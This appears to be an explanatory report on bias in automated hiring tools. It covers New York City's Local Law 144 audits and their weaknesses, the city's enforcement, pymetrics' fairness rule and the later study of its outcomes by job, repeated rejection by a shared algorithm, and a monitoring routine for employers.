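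Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works. Recruiters could choose to look at a list of software-recommended candidates before searching a database themselves. Their own searches produced lists that were fairer to men and women than the software's recommendations, but the lists were fairest when recruiters looked at the recommendations before searching.

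The Jobindex recruiters had more candidates to choose from than the participants in the experiment. They viewed an average of 106 résumés per job and could add anyone from a database of more than 180,000. The system also hid names, photos and gender. However, recruiters decided for themselves when to use the recommendations, so the searches that used them may have been for different kinds of jobs than the searches that didn't. The software was a specialised matching system rather than a general language model.

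More human intervention doesn't always improve hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who overrode a hiring test's recommendations more often tended to make worse hires. Kaya and Bogers cite another study in which experienced recruiters did worse with a high-quality AI system than with a lower-quality one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

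An employer can test its reviewers before relying on them. It could give two groups of reviewers the same applications and show only one group the model's recommendations, a few of which are deliberately wrong. If reviewers rarely catch the wrong ones, the employer could have them record their own judgement before they see the model's.

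## Carry out New York City's bias audit and judge its effects

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

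The city council passed the law in November 2021. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, published two drafts of the detailed rules before settling on a final version in April 2023 (*Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*, 2023). The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, about six months after the law's original start date.

Neither Local Law 144 nor its rules set a minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although an applicant might use that figure in a lawsuit under other laws. The employer also doesn't have to show that the tool predicts job performance. A program that chose applicants at random would usually do very well in a bias audit, even though its validity would be zero.

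### Which tools the law covers

The law covers a tool only if it meets two tests, the first of which concerns how the tool works. The tool must produce a simple output, such as a score, a recommendation or a ranking, and a computer must have determined, at least in part, which inputs count and how much. The law doesn't cover a filter that rejects everyone without a degree, because a person wrote the rule. Nor does it cover a composite of an ability test and an interview if someone set the two weights by hand.

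The second test concerns how the employer uses the output. The law applies only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives it more weight than any other single criterion
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's

Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 60% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the rating equal weight, so it doesn't need one.

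The city's first draft, from September 2022, also covered software used to "modify" a conclusion that someone had reached on other grounds, but the final rule covers only software used to overrule one. The change matters because people tend to go along with software, as participants did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. A recruiter who does the same can truthfully say the software never overruled anyone, so the employer may not need an audit.

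The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. Software that searches a database for people to invite is therefore exempt, although it affects who applies.

### Who may audit, and with what data

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor can't work for the vendor or for an employer that uses the tool, or have a financial stake in either. The rules don't require the auditor to have a licence or training, and the company that wants the audit normally chooses and pays the auditor.

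The audit works like this:

1. Collect "historical data", meaning records of how the tool scored or sorted real applicants. The records can come from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own.
2. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, use "test data" instead, and explain where it came from.
3. Calculate the selection rate for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two.
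4. Calculate the impact ratios within each of these three sets.
5. Count the people whose sex, race or ethnicity is unknown, and leave them out of the calculations.

The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's worked example of about 2,600 applicants, only one ratio is below 0.8. Seven of 17 Native American women were selected, a rate of 41.2% and a ratio of 0.79. If one more had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.90. A ratio means very little with numbers this small, so the exemption is reasonable. The auditor still has to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

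An audit is required to cover fewer groups than ordinary discrimination law protects. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss the penalty that many language models apply to disabled candidates.

### A worked example with pass rates

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 800 women pass a screening tool.

men's selection rate = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

women's selection rate = 200 / 800 = 25%

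women's impact ratio = 25 / 30 = 0.83

The ratio is above the four-fifths threshold. But if women had passed at the men's rate, 240 would have passed instead of 200, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. With a tenth as many applicants, the same ratio could easily be due to chance. The rules don't require a significance test, but an employer should ask for one.

### Why the median can hide a gap

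Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates the share of each group that scored above it. Under the rules, this share is the group's scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 50% / 50%, or 1.0. The 20 highest scorers could still all belong to A, and if an employer interviewed only those 20, the impact ratio of its shortlist would be 0.

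That example is extreme, but the measure also makes tools whose scores follow a bell curve look fairer than they are, because the impact ratio usually falls as the cut-off rises. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, a tool would have an impact ratio above 0.8 in its audit but about 0.65 for an employer that interviews one applicant in 20.

The city's first draft was worse because it compared groups' average scores. Suppose one group averages 80 and another 70, for a ratio of 0.88. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio becomes 170/180, or 0.94, even though the applicants' ranking hasn't changed.

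In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticised both versions. They work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits. In one of their examples, two groups have the same average and median score, but one group's scores are more spread out. If both groups average 50, with standard deviations of 6 and 14, both of the city's measures would give a ratio of 1.0. But with a cut-off of 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second would pass, a ratio of 0.20.

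The researchers also had scores from a recruitment company for 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it passed anyone who scored above 50. The table shows the impact ratios for one model.

| Group | Ratio of average scores | Ratio of shares above the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
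| Hispanic or Latino | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Two or more races | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Black | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The median showed the low ratio for Black candidates, which the average score would have hidden, but it missed the low ratio for people of two or more races. Filippi and colleagues made 20 comparisons, one by sex and one by ethnicity for each model. In four of them, the median and the real cut-off gave different results on whether some group was below 0.8, and in three of the four the median made the model look better. One of those three was a difference between 0.80 and 0.79, which hardly matters. The median therefore did fairly well here, but it would probably do worse for an employer that passes only a few people.

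Filippi and colleagues propose calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off. An auditor could then report the average ratio, or the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For Black candidates in the table, that share was 33%. These measures help a vendor that doesn't know where its customers will set the cut-off. But in their simplest form, they weight a cut-off that passes 95% of people the same as one that passes 5%.

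If an employer knows its cut-off, calculating the ratio at that cut-off is simpler, and Filippi and colleagues also prefer it. If the employer ranks applicants instead, it can set the cut-off at the number it usually interviews. The rules don't require this calculation, but they set only a minimum, so an auditor can add it.

### Publication, notice and penalties

The employer must publish the audit's date and a summary on the employment section of its website. The summary must explain the data and give the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each category, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and keep all this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

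An employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using such a tool and say which characteristics it will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. In the survey by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, the option of a human evaluation mattered to job seekers about twice as much as an independent audit, which the city does require.

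A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. A company that used one unaudited tool every day for a year would owe at most $546,500, not counting missing notices. That could hurt a small firm, but a large employer could easily lose more in a discrimination lawsuit that relied on its published ratios.

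### Few employers have published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large check on compliance, made a few months after the law came into force. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
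|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers whose audits they already knew about, which would tend to raise the rate.

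The figures don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software at all, or might give the software's score no more weight than a recruiter's opinion. It could also have sent its notices by email, which the students wouldn't have seen because they didn't submit applications. Some documents may have been hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

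They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Whether stopping helps applicants depends on what replaced the tools. A recruiter skimming résumés isn't audited and may be no fairer.

Few more audits have appeared over time. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching up to November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, although employers need a new audit every year to keep using a tool.

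People who work with the law mostly blame its definitions. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 for *Auditing Work* (2024), and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors have a reason to complain, because a broader law would bring them more business. But the rules support their complaint about the definition, since an employer can leave the law's scope by lowering a weight from 60% to 50%.

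### What the published audits show

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later sample, found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

These results differ less than they seem to. A full audit contains 23 ratios, and three of them are always 1.0 because they belong to the highest-scoring groups. If each of the other 20 independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Many of the categories are also small, so some low ratios are probably due to chance. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

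Published audits are probably a favourable sample. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Clients of several audit firms paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though possibly because it stopped using the tool in New York.

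Suppose that 100 employers pay for audits and half get a low ratio. If 60% of those with good results publish, but only 20% of the others do, the public will see 40 audits. Ten of these, or 25%, will have a low ratio, when the true share is 50%. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so nobody can correct the published figures for this. An employer's lawyer might well think it safer to risk a fine of $1,500 a day than to publish a table that opposing lawyers could use as evidence.

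Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several audits these people far outnumbered those with known details. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. If s people from a group passed out of n who applied, and x further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate is somewhere between

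s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

In the earlier example, 200 of 800 women passed. Suppose that the tool also assessed 100 people whose sex is unknown. If they were all women, the women's pass rate would be 200/900, or 22%, if they all failed, and 300/900, or 33%, if they all passed. The men's rate would still be 30%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.74 to 1.11, compared with the published 0.83.

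Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this calculation. That is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants passed. If 25 of the 100 did, the women's ratio would be between 0.76 and 0.91, again holding the men's rate fixed. Auditors usually have this number already, but the rules don't require them to publish it.

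Some audits contain little evidence about real applicants. Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. One auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator, which can show that the auditor's spreadsheet works but not how the tool treats people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Even audits based on real applicants may contain little information about the employer that publishes them. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published on HireVue's tools seem to include results from the same analyses. The rules allow employers to share data this way, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue.

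Many audits also had simpler faults. In 86% of them, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the highest rate is the denominator. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy of the old one.

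Auditors and vendors sometimes drew conclusions that the data couldn't support. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A buyer should ignore such verdicts and ask for the counts, the cut-off and the source of the data.

### How the city has enforced the law

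The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This suits the law badly because rejected applicants rarely know whether software scored them, and can't know how much weight the employer gave the score. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective".

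The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's helpline, and most of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to send the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt describe these tests and the rest of the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the most active auditors under the law and gains if employers expect tougher enforcement.

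The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies were on the list because researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found their audits. These companies had at least tried to comply, so the check doesn't measure compliance among employers that published no audit.

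The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because a department that relies on complaints and doesn't receive most of them would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were widespread. The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, keep better records, get technical help from another city agency and check more closely whether employers renew their audits every year.

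It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because better complaint forms won't help applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about.

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

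The department has so far given much of its attention to prices and subscriptions, and it isn't clear whether any employer has paid a penalty under Local Law 144. An employer that has avoided an audit by reading the definition narrowly should still write down its reasons now, including how much weight it gives the software's output and some evidence that recruiters do depart from it.

### Whether the law changed who gets hired

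None of these studies measured whether Local Law 144 changed who gets hired. Wright and colleagues think researchers can't tell from the public record whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor. Published audits can't show the law's effect because there are no figures from before the law to compare them with, and employers choose whether to appear in them.

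Publishing the audits was supposed to lead applicants to avoid employers with poor ratios, and employers to demand better tools from vendors. It seems unlikely that many applicants avoided employers this way. The students in Wright and colleagues' study were trained and knew what to look for, but they still clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer in search of an audit, and often didn't find one. None of the audits explained the results well enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. An applicant who needs work may also apply to an employer with a ratio of 0.7 because they have no better offer.

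Pressure on vendors is more plausible. A vendor that expects its customers to publish ratios has a reason to improve those ratios before the audit, and nobody outside the company would see the earlier version of the tool. Such improvements could have helped applicants outside New York, since vendors sell the same tools elsewhere. The pressure could also have led vendors to improve the ratio at the median score while leaving a gap among the highest scorers.

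A proper test would compare each group's selection rates before and after July 2023, both for jobs in New York and for similar jobs at the same employers in other cities. Employers and vendors hold those records, and few have released them voluntarily. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To find out what the audits achieved, the researchers would also need data on applicants who never became employees.

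## Check real outcomes job by job

A model can meet its fairness target in testing and miss it with real applicants. The best evidence comes from pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests. It applied a fairness rule to every model it built and paid outside researchers to check the process in 2020. It later gave its records of 4.2 million applications to a different team.

### The rule that pymetrics applied

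The games come from psychology experiments, and nobody wins or loses them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how the company built a model for a client:

1. An analyst asks the client how it measures performance in the role. Between 50 and 100 of its high-performing employees then play the games.
2. A data scientist chooses a comparison group from pymetrics' database to resemble the likely applicants.
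3. An algorithm finds the features of people's play that best separate the employees from the comparison group.
4. The data scientist runs the model on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players who gave their sex and race, and calculates impact ratios.
5. If a ratio is below 0.8, the search continues with other features. If no model is both accurate enough and above 0.8, the analyst may ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or the company abandons the model.

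The rule amounts to

choose the most accurate model whose impact ratios are all at least 0.8

Unlike penalised training, the rule does not reward raising a ratio that is already above 0.8, with one exception. When two models are equally accurate, the data scientist picks the less biased one, according to company documentation quoted by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

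Few employers or vendors have specified a balance this clearly. The rule covered two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, but not age, disability or combinations of race and sex. The company tested each model with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles.

### What the early reviews checked

Researchers at Northeastern University audited the process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university and paid in full before it saw the findings. The researchers kept the right to publish but first had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem. The lead auditor agreed not to work for a competitor, according to *Algorithm Audits*, the team's page about the project. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper says they didn't alter the audit's methods or results.

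The auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed models. They also gave the system manipulated employee data to see whether it would approve a biased model. Each time, the resulting model either failed the fairness check or met the rule. The software did not prevent a data scientist from releasing an unchecked model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second person's review. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed.

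The auditors had agreed not to examine whether pymetrics' games predict job performance, how its models treated combinations of race and sex, or how it tested models after release. They also warned that the test group might not resemble the people who would apply for a particular job.

Researchers at pymetrics later published results for real applicants. The Black–White impact ratio averaged 0.93 across 52 jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about 10% of the jobs would have been below 0.8 despite the high average.

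### How pooled figures hide gaps

Suppose a vendor's models screen applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
| Job Y | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are equal, but each job has a large gap. A Black applicant rejected for job X gains nothing when another Black applicant is hired for job Y.

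Pooling jobs can mislead even when every gap favours the same group. Suppose one job passes 90% of White and 70% of Black applicants, and another passes 40% and 30%. If 300 of 400 Black applicants apply for the easier job and 300 of 400 White applicants apply for the harder one, the pooled rates are 60% for Black applicants and 53% for White applicants. Black applicants appear to be ahead, although their pass rate is less than 0.8 times the White rate at both jobs. An auditor who pools a vendor's data from several employers, as Local Law 144 allows, can miss both kinds of gap.

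Bommasani and colleagues therefore analysed each of pymetrics' 1,746 positions separately, using applications from December 2018 to December 2022. They published the results in May 2026.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
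| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest group's rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

(Stanford HAI's summary describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.)

Most of these gaps were large. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions, so the 11,513 missing recommendations imply an average gap of about 29 percentage points between their recommendation rate and the highest group's. If the highest group's rate was 60%, for example, the Black rate would have been about 31%.

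Only four positions had adverse impact on White applicants, so it was probably rare for large gaps to run in opposite directions, as they do in jobs X and Y. Pooling seems to have hidden the gaps mainly by averaging them with results from many positions where the groups did about equally well.

Only 17 positions had adverse impact on women, and only one on men. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, a group that pymetrics' rule didn't check separately.

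### How certain the gaps are

To decide whether a gap was too large to attribute to chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 meets the usual standard. For job X, z is 4.4.

Even if no model treated any group differently, testing hundreds of positions this way could produce dozens of false alarms. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and requires stronger evidence than usual for all but the last. With 100 tests, the tenth result's probability of arising by chance normally has to be below 0.5% rather than 5%. The correction is meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions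 flagged, or around four of the 82.

Without the correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% on Asian applicants. The corrected figures are better for judging the vendor as a whole, but an employer with one position runs only one test. Bommasani and colleagues also note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to a regulator deciding which employers to investigate.

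A bigger uncertainty is that about 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because they couldn't count these applicants or assess positions where fewer than 30 people gave their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low. People who state their race may play the games differently from people who don't, and employers that allow the question may differ from those that refuse.

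The study also didn't measure validity, so it can't show whether accepting the gaps made predictions more accurate. A model with a ratio of 0.6 might have predicted performance well, in which case the employer would face a real trade-off. Or it might have favored a style of play that current employees happened to share, and the employer would be turning people away without any gain in accuracy. Pymetrics showed its validation studies in confidence to the 2020 auditors, who urged the company to publish them.

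### Why testing before release missed the gaps

The researchers don't know what caused the disparities, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. The most likely explanation is one the auditors had warned about, that the test group differed from the real applicants. Pymetrics drew its test group from past players across many jobs and countries, so a model could have a ratio of 0.85 in that group and 0.6 among applicants for an engineering job in one city. This could happen if, for instance, an employer recruited White applicants mostly from specialist courses and Black applicants mostly from a general job board, because the White and Black applicants would then differ in ways that White and Black people in the test group didn't.

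If so, the 2020 audit and the 2026 study are both right. The audit found that pymetrics followed its rule before release, and the study found that following the rule wasn't enough.

Pymetrics told the auditors that, as a second safeguard, it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The company may later have withdrawn some of the models behind the 82 positions, but replacing a model doesn't help the people it has already rejected.

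The vendor, Pymetrics, hasn't publicly explained the results, and its current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Pymetrics deserves credit for sharing the data under terms that gave it no veto over the findings. It could see the paper 30 days before publication but could remove only confidential information. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that other vendors may now be less willing to make such an agreement.

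### Rejection by every employer

A person who applied to two pymetrics clients usually didn't get two independent assessments. The company let people play its assessment games only once every 330 days and reused the results for later applications. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so an applicant could get exactly the same score twice, although this rarely happened.

To see whether this led to repeated rejection, Bommasani and colleagues compared the data with an independence baseline, the share of people who would be rejected for every position if the decisions were unrelated. For three positions with rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%.

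Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been independent, the models would have rejected about 3% from all four at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. The study's own baseline instead uses the rejection rate for each position. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. That result has received more attention, but it represents only about 21 people.

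When Bommasani and colleagues looked at the study in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies, they found that rejection by every employer was about as common as the baseline predicts. They therefore suggest that the excess of such rejections in pymetrics' data may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Suppose half of applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, while the other half are weak and face a 60% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for being rejected by all four employers is 2.6%. But all four would reject 6.6% of applicants, even if each employer used its own test and shared no information. Differences in applicants' quality could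 therefore explain some of the excess at pymetrics, and the researchers had no separate measure of quality with which to check.

The researchers also used a simulation to estimate how many applications a person would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. They asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and got results for 939. At least 52 models would have recommended each of them, but applicants don't apply to all 495 jobs. When the researchers considered only models for jobs that applicants with overlapping applications had tried, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline. The average person in the data had applied to 1.24 positions.

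### Is repeated rejection unfair?

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, argues that people shut out by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to the system if an easy alternative would shut out fewer people. She suggests adding some randomness to screening.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm shuts out more people. If 90 employers have one job each and 100 people apply, ten people will be left without one whether or not the employers share a model. The person a shared model ranks second will get the next employer's job, whereas with separate models someone could come second on every list and get nothing. Hedden and Raghavan also think that passing a screening stage is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

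They also reject an appeal to equal chances. Fairness may require a lottery between people with equal claims, but applicants differ in merit, so their claims to a job aren't equal. They add that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to detect. The pymetrics study supports this, since one vendor's records were enough to examine 156 employers.

The argument about the number of jobs is convincing on total unemployment, but it doesn't resolve the complaint of someone whose score is wrong. A person who played the games with a fever would lose one opportunity if each employer ran its own test, but with pymetrics the same result could count against them at other employers for 330 days. Replying to a similar objection, Hedden and Raghavan say that a good shared algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as education, and that rewarding repeated attempts favours people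 with more time and money. They call a system that ignores such changes a caricature, but pymetrics came close to one during each 330-day period.

Hedden and Raghavan find an argument about information more convincing. Suppose a shared model wrongly rejects 20% of able applicants, while separate models each wrongly reject 25%. Two employers sharing the model would both reject the same 20%. If they used separate models whose mistakes were unrelated, both would reject only about 6%. Each employer has a reason to choose the more accurate shared model, even though both then reject a larger share of able applicants. Averaging several models into one shared score could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is practical.

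An applicant who is repeatedly rejected has a good complaint if the score behind the rejections is unreliable or irrelevant to the job and they have no way to replace it. Repetition alone doesn't make the rejections unfair.

### A monitoring routine

An employer can use the following routine for each model that screens applicants.

| | What to do |
|---|---|
| Level | Calculate selection rates for each job, at the cut-off actually used, for every group named in the employer's written specification |
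| Frequency | Monthly for busy jobs, otherwise whenever enough new people have applied, and after any change to the model, the cut-off or the advertising |
| Sample size | Set it in advance from the smallest gap that the employer wants to detect |
| Response | Name the person who must act, the result that triggers action and the deadline |

The sample size needed depends on how selective the job is. The table shows roughly how many applicants the employer needs in each of two equally sized groups for an 80% chance of detecting a gap.

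| Higher group's pass rate | True impact ratio of 0.8 | True impact ratio of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 90 |
| 20% | 1,440 | 325 |
| 5% | 6,700 | 1,500 |

If one group is much larger, the smaller group needs only about half as many applicants as it would if the groups were equal in size. An employer with too few applicants should first combine several months of data for the same job. If it has to combine jobs, it should compare people within each job and then add up the shortfalls. Large gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out.

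Checking more often produces more false alarms. If no real gap exists and an employer tests each month's applicants separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Using a stricter 1% level for the monthly checks reduces this to 11%. The employer can then test the whole year's data at the usual 5% level.

The trigger should be the ratio in the employer's own specification. The call centre that chose an expected ratio of 0.71 would get constant alarms at 0.8 and learn nothing from them. A ratio of 0.55 with enough applicants would mean that the forecast was wrong, and the company should then:

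1. Check for errors, such as missing records or a changed cut-off.
2. Stop automatic rejections for that job and have people read the applications, without looking at the model's score.
3. Find out whether the applicants or the model changed, and ask the vendor for its results on the same job.
4. Fix or replace the model before the next round of hiring. Changing the results of people who have already been assessed, because of their race, risks the kind of claim New Haven lost in *Ricci*.

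The employer should also check every year whether scores predict later performance. If it let a small random share of applicants below the cut-off through to the next stage, it would get some evidence about the people it normally rejects. This would also give a few people with wrong scores another chance, much as Creel suggests. A single employer would hire few of these applicants, so it might need several years to learn much.

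Only the vendor can see whether the same applicants are failing at every employer that uses its test. Before signing, a buyer can ask for the number of applicants this happens to, the impact ratios for each job, and a right for applicants to retake the test after a few weeks.
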